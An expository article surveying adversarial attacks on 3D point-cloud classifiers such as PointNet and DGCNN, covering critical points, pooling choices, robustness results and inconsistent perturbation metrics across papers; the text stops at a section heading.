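# Adversarial perturbations of point clouds against 3D deep networks

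## Point clouds, the networks that read them, and adversarial changes

An adversarial perturbation of a point cloud is a small, deliberate change to 3D data that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. For example, moving the points of a bottle by amounts a viewer hardly notices can make a network label it a sofa. Lidar scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds as their raw output. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) lists self-driving cars, drones, robotics and healthcare among the fields that feed 3D data to neural networks. Research on the problem began in 2018 and grew out of work on images, where Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that tiny changes could mislead a classifier.

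### From sensor to point cloud

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space. Each point has x, y and z coordinates, and some sensors add another value, such as colour or the strength of the reflected light. Software stores the coordinates of n points as a table with n rows and three columns, but shuffling the rows does not change the cloud. The table also does not record which points belong to the same surface. Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran (2026) point out in *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* that two objects can stand side by side with nothing in the data to mark the gap between them.

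A lidar fires short laser pulses in known directions and times each echo. Light covers the distance twice, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds after its pulse means the surface is about 15 metres away. Direction and distance fix one point, and some networks also take the strength of the echo, called intensity, as a fourth input. The beams fan out, so a car at 60 metres returns far fewer points than the same car at 10. A scanner also measures only in a fixed set of directions, so an attack meant to work on a real scanner, rather than on a data file, cannot place points just anywhere.

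A depth camera records a distance for every pixel of an image. Some cameras project a pattern of infrared dots and calculate depth from how far each dot appears displaced, while others time reflected light, as a lidar does. Each pixel's position and distance, combined with the lens geometry, give a point's x, y and z coordinates. According to Kamal and colleagues, outdoor datasets usually come from lidar and indoor ones from depth cameras. Both kinds of sensor record only the surfaces that face them, so the back of a chair is missing unless someone scans from several positions and merges the results.

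### PointNet

Convolutional networks, the standard tool for images, expect a regular grid. Early 3D work therefore converted the points into small cubes called voxels, or rendered pictures of the object from several sides. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) takes the coordinates directly as input. Since n points can be listed in n! orders, the network must give the same answer for all of them. The *PointNet* classifier does this in four steps.

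1. A small side network takes in the whole cloud and outputs a 3×3 matrix. Multiplying every point by that matrix turns the object towards a standard pose.
2. One small network processes each point by itself, with the same weights for every point. Its layers have widths 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024, so three coordinates become 1,024 numbers. A second alignment matrix, 64×64, acts partway through.
3. Max pooling takes the resulting table, with n rows and 1,024 columns, and keeps only the largest value in each column. What remains is one list of 1,024 numbers, however many points came in.
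4. An ordinary classifier with layers of 512 and 256 units turns that list into one score per class.

Without the alignment matrices, the network computes f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ(max h(xᵢ)), where h is the per-point network, the maximum is taken over the points separately for each of h's 1,024 outputs, and γ is the classifier. Because a maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, neither does f. The output depends only on the points that supply these maxima, which are called critical points.

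Qi and colleagues compared the alternatives on ModelNet40, a set of object models in 40 classes. A plain network classified 24.2% of the objects correctly from the unsorted table and 45.0% when the rows were sorted first. Treating the points as a sequence gave 78.5%, average pooling gave 83.8%, and max pooling gave 87.1%. Adding both alignment matrices to max pooling raised accuracy to 89.2%. For segmentation, where each point needs its own label, the network appends the pooled list to each point's features and runs another shared network on the result.

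PointNet also held up well on poor input. With half the points missing, its accuracy fell by 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the experimenters chose the points to keep. These tests did not involve an adversary. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) chose PointNet as their target in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* partly because of this reputation for robustness. Charles Qi was also the first author of the PointNet paper.

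### Neighbourhoods and attention

Step 2 processes each point separately, so PointNet cannot directly detect fine local shapes such as edges or handles. The later families of networks differ mainly in how they address this limitation.

*PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) picks a well-spread subset of points as centres, groups the points within a set radius of each centre, and runs a small PointNet on every group. It then repeats these steps on the output, combining small features into larger ones. With the same 1,024 points per object, it reached 90.7% accuracy on ModelNet40.

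*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours. For each neighbour, a small shared network takes the point and the offset to that neighbour, and the maximum of the outputs over all neighbours gives the point its new features. Every layer finds the neighbours again, by similarity of features instead of position, so points on the two wings of an aircraft can become neighbours. If the small network ignores the offset, this reduces to PointNet's per-point step.

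Point transformers replace the maximum with attention, a weighted sum whose weights the network computes from the data. In *PCT* (2020), every point attends to the whole cloud. *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) restricts attention to each point's 16 nearest neighbours, which limits the computation needed for large scenes. Its network scored 93.7% on ModelNet40. The gain over PointNet was much larger on S3DIS, a set of scanned office interiors, where the network scored 70.4% against PointNet's 41.1% in mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes.

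The most widely used successor treats a point cloud as a sorted list instead of a set. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Point Transformer V3*, found that searching for neighbours took 28% of the previous version's running time. They instead lay a fine grid over space, sort the points along a curve that passes through every cell, cut the sorted list into patches and apply attention within each patch. This widened the field of view from 16 points to 1,024 and made the network about three times as fast. The PointNet paper had argued against sorting because no order stays stable in general when points move slightly. Wu and colleagues accept some loss of precision about which points are neighbours, and use several different curves to reduce it. Results on PointNet cannot show whether an attacker can exploit the instability, because PointNet has no sorting step.

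### ModelNet40

ModelNet40 consists of 12,311 CAD models, which are shapes drawn on a computer and so have none of the noise and gaps of real scans. The models fall into 40 classes, such as airplane, bottle, chair and toilet, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. For PointNet, Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points uniformly over the surface of each model and scaled the cloud to fit a ball of radius 1. Xiang and colleagues prepared the data the same way for their attacks.

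Scaling removes information about an object's real size, so the same shift can represent very different distances. If the models were life-size, a shift of 0.02 would move a point on a 30-centimetre bottle by about 3 millimetres and a point on a 60-metre airliner by about 60 centimetres. The figure 0.02 is also a useful reference because it is the standard deviation of the random jitter added to PointNet's training clouds.

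Attackers have practical reasons to keep using ModelNet40. Each cloud has a single label, so successful attacks are easy to count. The PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and Point Transformer papers all report accuracy on it, so anyone can train a victim model and check it against a published number. The clouds have no noise or occlusion, so a wrong answer on an altered cloud is normally caused by the alteration. Once the first attack papers had used ModelNet40, later ones needed it for comparison.

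Two features of ModelNet40 can make an attack's success rate misleading. PointNet already misclassifies about one in nine unmodified test clouds, so a raw error count overstates the attack's success unless those clouds are excluded. The classes also vary widely in size, which is why Xiang and colleagues attacked only objects from the ten largest. A more serious limitation is that ModelNet40's clouds are sampled from every side of a CAD model, which no single scan could capture. ScanObjectNN, with about 15,000 samples in 15 classes taken from real indoor scans, is a harder and more realistic test of a classifier.

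### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a model gives a wrong output. This limit, the perturbation budget, can cap the distance between the original and changed clouds or the number of points the attacker may change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder.

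Xiang and colleagues wrote the targeted problem as an optimisation that minimises the distance D(x, x′) between the original cloud x and a changed cloud x′, subject to the classifier assigning x′ to the chosen class. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also requires D(x, x′) to stay below a fixed value. The success rate is the main result under such a limit, but without one an attack can succeed almost every time, so the size of the changes is more informative.

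In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights and gradients, and so knows exactly how the output responds to each coordinate. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the weights and either queries the model or builds the example on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it fools the other model too. The terms are not always used this strictly. Ji and colleagues call their benchmark black-box, yet they assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and can train a copy of it. Naderi and Bajić would call such partial knowledge "gray-box". A black-box result is therefore hard to judge without knowing what information the attacker had. Ji and colleagues also criticize most earlier work for being white-box and so not reflecting real threats, since outsiders seldom obtain the weights of a deployed model. That is a fair description of likely attackers,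 but white-box tests are still the way to learn how badly a model can fail.

Attackers have three basic edits:

- Shifting moves existing points, so that xᵢ becomes xᵢ + δᵢ and the number of points stays the same.
- Adding places k new points in the cloud, which then has n + k.
- Deleting removes points and leaves the rest where they were.

Xiang and colleagues shifted and added points but ruled out deleting them, because they wanted the points to keep covering the object's surface. Later researchers dropped that restriction. One well-known deletion attack scores every point by its contribution to the classification and removes those with the highest scores. Adding or deleting points changes how many the cloud contains, so researchers can't compare the old and new versions point by point and instead use measures based on nearest neighbours.

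### From 2018 to 2026

Two groups studied adversarial attacks on 3D classifiers at about the same time in 2018. Su and colleagues applied existing image attacks and found PointNet harder to fool than networks that work on voxels. Xiang and colleagues judged that attack on PointNet ineffective and designed their own. They took 25 test objects from each of ten classes and tried to make the network classify each object as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 attempts. Shifting points succeeded in every attempt, given full access to the network's weights. Xiang and colleagues' paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. That year, Zhou and colleagues published DUP-Net, an early defence that removes outlying points and then fills the surface in again.

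Much of the work that followed tried to make attacks less noticeable. *PWAVEP* (2026) recounts that attacks adapted from images tended to leave stray points away from the object's surface. Researchers responded with methods that follow the surface or hide the change where the shape is already complicated. By 2023 there were many attacks and defences, but Ji and colleagues complained that the results could not be compared because papers used different datasets, budgets, metrics and assumptions about the attacker.

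*Point Transformer V3 Extreme* (2024) reports that an extended Point Transformer V3 won the 2024 Waymo challenge in semantic segmentation, the labelling of every lidar point in a street scene. Research has since shifted towards pre-training one large network on many kinds of point cloud. *3D sans 3D Scans* (2025) trains Point Transformer V3 on point clouds generated from video, and *Utonia* (2026) aims at a single encoder for all point clouds. Kamal and colleagues attribute most of the recent gains in accuracy to better training and larger models, and less to new architectures. A tester therefore needs to report how the victim network was trained as well as its architecture.

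Published attacks have often kept to the older setting of classifying single objects. *Topo-ADV* (2026), which alters a shape's topology where earlier attacks altered its geometry, opens with an airplane that PointNet classifies as a piano. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) still reports its results on ModelNet40, where a model without the paper's defence classified 70.99% of clean clouds correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% under one attack that shifted points, 0.04% under one that added points, and 53.04% when 200 points were deleted. These objects have about a thousand points each, whereas a scan in the Waymo data covers a whole street, and the network must label every point.

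## Why attacks on point sets differ from attacks on images

An attack on an image changes the brightness of pixels on a fixed grid. A point cloud has no grid, so an attacker changes the positions or number of points. The networks also respond differently. Small movements of many input points have no effect on PointNet's output, which can depend heavily on the other points. This explains PointNet's good results on damaged data and much of how attacks on it work.

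### Critical points

Leaving the alignment matrices aside for now, PointNet's output is f = γ(u), where u is its pooled list of K numbers. For each position j, at least one point supplies the maximum, so uⱼ = hⱼ(xᵢ) for some i. Choosing one such point for every j gives a set of at most K critical points, or fewer if one point supplies several maxima. These points alone produce the same u as the whole cloud, and therefore the same output.

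Qi and colleagues proved that any cloud that includes the critical points and stays inside the upper-bound shape gets exactly the same scores as the original. The upper-bound shape is the set of all positions where a new point would leave the max-pooled vector u unchanged, because none of the point's K features exceeds the current maximum for that feature.

The gradient follows from the same argument. For one class score f, the chain rule gives

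∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂γ/∂uⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ),

where the sum runs only over the features whose maximum comes from point i. For a point that supplies no maximum the sum is empty, so its gradient is exactly zero. The deletion attack in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) relies on this and scores only the critical points. The gradient maps in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024) make the effect visible: the base of a wing has zero gradient, and along the wing's edge the values change sharply from one point to the next.

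Image networks also use max pooling, but over small windows. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* that a typical window covers 2×2 values, whereas PointNet takes each maximum over about a thousand points.

The bound of K critical points is weak in practice, because K and the usual number of points in a test cloud are both 1,024. Actual counts are lower, however. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019) reports about 450 to 500 critical points for ModelNet clouds of 2,048, roughly a quarter of the data. Each of PointNet's two alignment matrices also comes from a small network with its own max pooling over all the points. A point that is not critical in the main network can be critical there, and moving it then changes the matrix that multiplies every other point. In the full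 PointNet, the gradient is therefore certain to vanish only for points outside all three critical sets.

### A cloud of four points

A zero gradient only describes very small movements of a point, and larger ones can still matter. Take a network that computes two features for each point, h₁ = x and h₂ = y, and keeps the maximum of each over the cloud, u₁ and u₂. It classifies the cloud as "table" if u₁ − u₂ is positive and "lamp" if it is negative. The cloud contains A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.2, 0.8), C = (0.5, 0.5) and D = (0.1, 0.2), with z ignored. A has the largest x and B the largest y, so A and B are critical, and C and D have zero gradient.

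| Edit | Pooled features | Score u₁ − u₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | table |
| A moves from x = 0.9 to x = 0.75 | (0.75, 0.8) | −0.05 | lamp |
| C moves from y = 0.5 to y = 0.6 | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | table |
| C moves from y = 0.5 to y = 0.95 | (0.9, 0.95) | −0.05 | lamp |
| D disappears | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | table |
| A disappears | (0.5, 0.8) | −0.3 | lamp |
| B disappears | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4 | table |
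| A new point appears at (0, 0.95) | (0.9, 0.95) | −0.05 | lamp |

An attacker who follows the gradient would never move C, although moving it far enough changes the label. Deleting B, a critical point, makes the network more certain of its answer. Critical points therefore affect the output but do not necessarily support the predicted class. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, criticised the theory for this reason and proposed a score for each point instead.

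The example also shows that raising a pooled feature is easier than lowering it. One point placed far enough out raises the maximum regardless of the other points. To bring the first feature below 0.4, an attacker must move or delete both A and C, because C sets the maximum once A is gone. On a densely sampled surface, the point with the second-highest value usually lies close to the critical point and has nearly the same feature value. This helps explain why PointNet lost so little accuracy when half the points were missing.

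Experiments on real networks support the account, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) describes an attack that tries to change as few points as possible. About 50% of the points it selected were critical points of PointNet, and 80% were either critical or among the five nearest points to a critical one. If a quarter of the points are critical and scattered over the object, about 80% of all points would meet the second criterion by chance. The 50% figure is more informative, at roughly twice the chance level under the same assumption. Deletion experiments give clearer evidence. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was 87.7% when Zheng and colleagues removed 200 of 1,024 points at random, and 58.1% when they chose the 200 from the critical set.

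### Coordinates, counts and surfaces

Xiang and colleagues gave three reasons why image attacks do not carry over directly. Point clouds have no regular grid of pixel values for an attacker to adjust, new points can go anywhere in space, and the usual distance measures assume that the number of inputs stays the same.

An attack on an image changes the pixels' values but not their positions. In a point cloud, the coordinates are the data, so moving any point changes the shape. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that small geometric changes are often easier to notice than small pixel changes, and that limiting the size of geometric changes does not by itself prevent implausible deformations.

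Attacks on point sets differ from attacks on images partly because points are samples of a surface and can be moved off it, while pixels stay on a fixed grid. If an attacker slides a point 0.02 along a flat table top, the result is another fair sample of the same table. Lifting the point by 0.02 leaves it floating above the table. A limit on distance treats the two moves alike, although only the second changes the object's apparent shape.

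An attacker can also change the number of points. The network still receives a value for a blacked-out pixel, but it receives nothing for a deleted point. Adding points is easy because max pooling accepts any number of them and ignores duplicates. Qi and colleagues used this when they turned handwritten digits into sets of 256 points and filled the smaller sets with copies of an existing point. Under average pooling, the copies would pull the average towards that point. In their attack by addition, Xiang and colleagues start the new points on top of existing ones and then move them.

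### Neighbourhoods that switch

PointNet's output changes continuously as a point moves, because the maximum of continuous functions is continuous. Networks that group points into neighbourhoods lack this property. If PointNet++ uses a radius of 0.2, a point that moves from 0.199 to 0.201 away from a centre drops out of that centre's group. The network picks its centres by repeatedly taking the point farthest from those already chosen, which tends to select stray points.

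Suppose a point in DGCNN has two candidates for the last place on its list of neighbours, one 0.100 to its left and the other 0.101 to its right. If the point moves 0.001 to the right, the right-hand candidate becomes closer and takes the place. The offset to this last neighbour then jumps from 0.100 leftwards to 0.100 rightwards, a change 200 times as large as the movement. The switch can also change which neighbours the later layers find. The gradient does not account for such switches, because it treats the current list of neighbours as fixed.

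Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, cite these changing neighbourhoods as one reason for DGCNN's fragility. Their own measurements give only partial support. They attacked ordinarily trained networks on ModelNet40 with full access to the weights:

- When the attack limited the combined length of all the shifts, DGCNN kept 55.27% accuracy and PointNet 80.02%, as the explanation predicts.
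- When it limited each coordinate separately and took 20 steps, DGCNN kept 7.50% and PointNet 11.35%, so both had largely failed.
- When it limited each coordinate and took a single step, DGCNN did better, with 80.88% against 62.84%.

CurveNet, which gathers features along curves through the cloud, kept 63.90% accuracy under the 20-step attack but only 0.41% when the attacker added 100 points. A network that withstands shifted points may therefore have almost no resistance to added ones.

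### The MNIST experiment

Xiang and colleagues suggested that PointNet's design might also protect image classifiers. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with LeNet, an early convolutional network. They altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the network's error. They then converted each image to black and white and sampled 256 points from the digit for PointNet to classify. The table gives each network's accuracy on the altered images.

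| ε | LeNet, original images | LeNet, black and white | PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 70.7% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.3 | 18.7% | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 28.0% | 63.8% |

At ε = 0.3, PointNet scored 96.8% and LeNet 18.7%, a gap of 78.1 percentage points. LeNet recovers 67.5 of those points on black-and-white images. If the threshold lies at half brightness, as in the conversion that Qi and colleagues used, this is because a change of 0.3 is too small to flip fully black or fully white pixels and can flip only the grey ones at the edges of strokes. At ε = 0.5, even fully black and fully white pixels can reach the threshold, and accuracy falls sharply for both networks.

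A more basic weakness of the experiment is that Xiang and colleagues made every altered image by attacking LeNet, so the results show only how well those images transfer to PointNet. An attacker targeting PointNet would use its own gradients to move, add or delete points. Shifting points in this way had succeeded every time on ModelNet40. Attacks in the same paper also transferred poorly between 3D networks, so an attack made on one model is weak evidence of another's robustness. Xiang and colleagues credited part of PointNet's robustness to max pooling, but this experiment did not vary the pooling.

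### Changing the pooling

*Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) estimates how much each point contributes to the prediction in versions of PointNet with different pooling. The Gini coefficient of these contributions, which is 0 if every point counts equally and close to 1 if a few points count for almost everything, was 0.91 for max pooling, 0.53 for average pooling and 0.49 for sum pooling. About 397 of 1,024 points supported the prediction under max pooling, compared with 868 under sum pooling. Moving a single point fooled the max-pooling network in 98.7% of cases, although that point usually ended up far from the object.

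Sun and colleagues tested whether the choice of pooling matters after adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and brings the cloud back within a set limit after each one. The attack used 7 steps in training and 200 in testing, and no coordinate could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. They compared pooling operations on ModelNet40 in PointNet and two other order-invariant networks, DeepSets and DSS.

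| Pooling | PointNet, clean | PointNet, attacked | DeepSets, attacked | DSS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Attention (ATT) | 73.5% | 22.1% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| Sorting (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% | 25.3% | 26.1% |

Max pooling did worse than sum pooling in all three networks. Sun and colleagues explain this with the critical-point derivation. For each feature, max pooling sends the training signal back to only one point, so the network learns little from each adversarial example. Sum pooling reaches every point but weights them equally, which makes classes harder to tell apart and lowers clean accuracy. FSPool sorts the values of each feature and learns a weight for each rank, which gave the best balance of the five pooling methods.

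Median pooling came last, although a few extreme values hardly move a median. PGD needs many more steps to raise the error of a median-pooling network, so the 7 steps used in training produce weak examples and the network learns little from them. Testing with 200 steps then exposes the weakness. Testing only with a weak attack can make median pooling look like the best choice. In a separate comparison, Sun and colleagues used a single-step attack and the ranking reversed, with 77.6% for median pooling, 72.8% for max and 44.4% for sum.

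These results are for adversarially trained networks, and they do not show that max pooling causes every failure. Even with the best fixed pooling, PointNet was still wrong on about three-quarters of the attacked clouds.

### Explanations beyond pooling

Alonso and colleagues trace the cause to the features a network learns. In their view, a network should respond weakly when points slide along the surface and strongly when the surface itself changes. They argue that ordinary training does not ensure this, so harmless differences in sampling can change the features greatly. They also apply an older argument from image research, that small changes to many inputs add up. A cloud of 1,024 points has only 3,072 coordinates, while a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the changes add up to less under the same limit per value.

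To test their idea, they gave each network extra information about local curvature and density, and penalised it for changing its prediction when a cloud was slightly rotated or jittered. For PointNet on ModelNet40, average accuracy over eight attacks rose from 37.90% to 53.09%. The extra information alone gave 39.12% and the penalty alone 42.47%. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a training method can help for reasons its designers did not intend. The average gain across five networks was also smaller on ScanObjectNN (8.83 percentage points) than on ModelNet40 (20.02).

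According to *3D-ANC* (2025), PointNet's features for unaltered clouds of different classes already overlap, so a small perturbation can move a cloud across a class boundary. Its plots show substantial overlap in several defended models too, but they do not measure how far a typical cloud lies from a boundary. In measurements by Alonso and colleagues, better separation of clean classes brought little protection. PointNet++ was more accurate than PointNet on clean clouds (91.25% against 89.95%), but the two were almost equal under the 20-step attack on individual coordinates (11.55% and 11.35%).

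### Attention-based networks

The derivation does not apply to attention. Attention weights are all positive, so every point a layer covers contributes and generally has a non-zero gradient. Zheng and colleagues had already noted that the theory covers only networks of the form γ(max h(xᵢ)). But some attention networks, such as PCT, still use max pooling, joining a max-pooled vector to an averaged one before the final classifier. By that stage each point's features depend on the rest of the cloud, so moving any point can alter the maxima.

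Spreading influence over more points has not removed the vulnerability. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) still lists PCT as vulnerable. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) tests PCT and Point Transformer, but with adversarial clouds generated on DGCNN, so that test measures transfer and cannot show how attention itself fails. None of the five networks that Alonso and colleagues attacked in 2026 is a transformer.

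*On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* reports that minor perturbations significantly changed the models' captions of point clouds, but that forcing a chosen output was much harder than with image models. It also attributes weak generalisation partly to the small size of labelled 3D datasets, a reason that would apply whatever pooling a model uses.

Newer work is still concerned with dependence on a few points, mostly when studying accidental damage. *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024) notes that point transformers tend to lose accuracy on corrupted data. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026), which adapts large pre-trained models, builds on earlier evidence that the most influential points under pooling are often corrupted outliers and that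 reducing their influence can improve robustness. Results on accidental outliers cannot show how well this remedy would work against an attacker who knows about it and places outliers deliberately.

Some newer designs are sensitive to changes that PointNet was not. Point Transformer relies on nearest neighbours, so its neighbourhoods can switch as DGCNN's do. Point Transformer V3 sorts the points into a list by grid cell, and a point that crosses a cell boundary near the middle of the grid can jump from one half of the list to the other. Mamba-style networks depend on the order even more directly, because they read the points one after another and carry a running state. *Mantis* (2026) found that pre-trained networks of this kind were most sensitive to reading order on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN. Those were ordinary scans, with no attacker moving points to disturb the order.

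## Measuring and limiting the size of a change

The accuracy figures above for adversarially trained networks apply only to a limit of 0.05 per coordinate. To use them, a tester needs to know what the limit measures, how large it is on a real object and whether anyone would notice a change of that size. Papers differ on all three, and some use the same name for different formulas.

### Five measures

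The original cloud P has n points, and the changed cloud P′ has n′ points. L2 and L∞ compare each point pᵢ with its shifted counterpart pᵢ + δᵢ. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance still work when the number of points changes. They use d(p, Q), the straight-line distance from a point p to the nearest point of a cloud Q.

| Measure | Formula | Edits it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) | shifting |
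| L∞ | largest absolute value of any coordinate of any δᵢ | shifting |
| Points changed (L0) | number of δᵢ that are not zero, or number of points added or deleted | all three, but not how far points moved |
| Chamfer, original to changed | (1/n) Σ d(p, P′) over all p in P | shifting, deleting |
| Chamfer, changed to original | (1/n′) Σ d(p′, P) over all p′ in P′ | shifting, adding |
| Hausdorff, either direction | the same, with the largest d in place of the average | the same as Chamfer in that direction |

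L2 combines the movement of all the points into one number, so a value of 0.32 can mean that each of 1,024 points moved by 0.01 or that a single point moved by 0.32. The term also refers to different quantities in different papers. Xiang and colleagues sum over the whole cloud in their formula, but *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes Xiang and colleagues' attack as limiting each point's shift separately. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* averages the lengths of the shifts.

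L∞ usually limits each coordinate separately, so under a limit of 0.16, a point that moves the full amount along x, y and z travels 0.16 × √3, or about 0.28. Both L2 and L∞ require matching each original point with its perturbed version, so merely swapping two rows of the table of points could count as a large change.

Counting points can require a threshold. In the addition attack of Xiang and colleagues, some new points barely move from their starting positions, so the count includes only points that end up farther from the object than a chosen distance. Raising that distance lowers the count.

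### Four corners of a square

We start with the corners of a flat unit square, (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and make one edit at a time. The table uses unsquared distances.

| Edit | Chamfer, changed to original | Chamfer, original to changed | Hausdorff, changed to original | Hausdorff, original to changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (1, 1, 0) to (1.1, 1, 0) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
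| Add (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.173 | 0 | 0.866 | 0 |
| Delete (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Duplicate (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the shift, L2 and L∞ are both 0.1. One point in four moved, so the average is 0.025.

The new point is 0.5 above the centre of the square, but it scores √0.75, or 0.866, because that is its distance to every corner. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance compare points only with other points, not with the surface between them. Even a point added on the surface, at the centre of the square, would score 0.707. With a dense sample of the square, the point above the surface would score about 0.5 and the one on it almost 0.

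When a corner is deleted, the distance from the changed cloud to the original is zero, because each remaining point still coincides with an original point. It would also be zero if three corners were deleted. Only the distance from the original to the changed cloud reflects the deletion, since a single missing corner is 1 away from its nearest remaining neighbour.

Adding only copies of existing points leaves the distance at zero in both directions. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* uses this when it adds points, starting from copies that change neither the distance nor PointNet's output. Copies can also lower the measured size of a real change. Adding four copies along with the hovering point reduces the average distance from the changed cloud to the original from 0.173 to 0.096, although the visible shape is the same.

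The distance from the changed cloud to the original can also be zero after a point has moved. If the point at (1, 1, 0) moves to (1, 0, 0), where the original already has a point, L2 is 1 but this distance is zero. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) describes Chamfer distance as the average displacement between the points, which is accurate only while each point stays closer to its own old position than to any other point's.

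### One name, several formulas

Xiang and colleagues use a one-way Chamfer distance, which measures squared distances only from the changed cloud to the original. They leave out the other direction because their additions keep every original point in place, so the distance in that direction would always be zero. This works for additions, but Ji and colleagues adopted the same formula for a benchmark that includes a deletion attack, where removing 200 of 1,024 points counts as a change of size zero.

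Wen and colleagues add the two directions for Chamfer distance but keep Hausdorff one-way. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, use the same two-way Chamfer formula, as does *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) for points inserted into simulated driving scenes. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* takes the larger of the two directions and does not square. Naderi and Bajić give Chamfer distance as a sum, with averaging as an option. Applied to the square, the printed formulas give these values:

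| Source | Chamfer: shift | Chamfer: add | Chamfer: delete | Hausdorff: shift | Hausdorff: add | Hausdorff: delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0 |
| *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* | 0.025 | 0.173 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.866 | 1 |
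| Naderi and Bajić | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

Ji and colleagues print the Hausdorff distance as min over x of max over x̂ of ‖x − x̂‖², where x is an original point and x̂ a changed one. This takes the squared distance from each original point to its farthest changed point, then returns the smallest of these. For the four corners of an unaltered unit square it gives 2, the squared diagonal, when the distance between identical clouds should be 0. Deleting a corner lowers the value to 1, so the damaged cloud gets a smaller distance than the intact one. Their text instead describes finding the nearest original point for each changed point and taking the largest of those distances. That is the formula of Xiang and colleagues, so the printed version is probably a slip. Anyone comparing with the distances Ji and colleagues report should check the released code.

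Naderi and Bajić describe Hausdorff distance in the same words, but their formula takes the largest distance from an original point to its nearest point in the changed cloud. It therefore gives 0 for the added point and 1 for the deleted corner, the reverse of what the description implies.

Squaring distances changes how edits compare. The added point scores 30 times as much as the shift under the formula of Wen and colleagues, but only 7 times as much under the unsquared one. Squaring gives less weight to many small shifts and more to a few large ones. Squared distances also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. Two successive shifts of 0.1 in the same direction have squared lengths of 0.01 each, but the combined shift has a squared length of 0.04. Xiang and colleagues therefore call theirs the "Chamfer measurement" rather than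 a distance.

The measured size of a change also depends on which points a paper averages over. When Xiang and colleagues add a compact cluster of points, they average over the cluster alone. For 100 points added to a cloud of 1,024, this gives a value about 11 times as large as averaging over all 1,124 points.

According to *3D-ANC*, Chamfer distance is often used in place of L2. The two can be converted into each other only when the shifts are small. If every point stays nearest to its own counterpart, the two-way squared Chamfer distance equals 2‖δ‖²/n, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change and n is the number of points. Otherwise the Chamfer distance is smaller, because some points are closer to another point than to their counterpart. A limit on L∞ therefore also limits Chamfer and Hausdorff distance, but points can move far while the Chamfer distance stays small.

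### Budgets in metres

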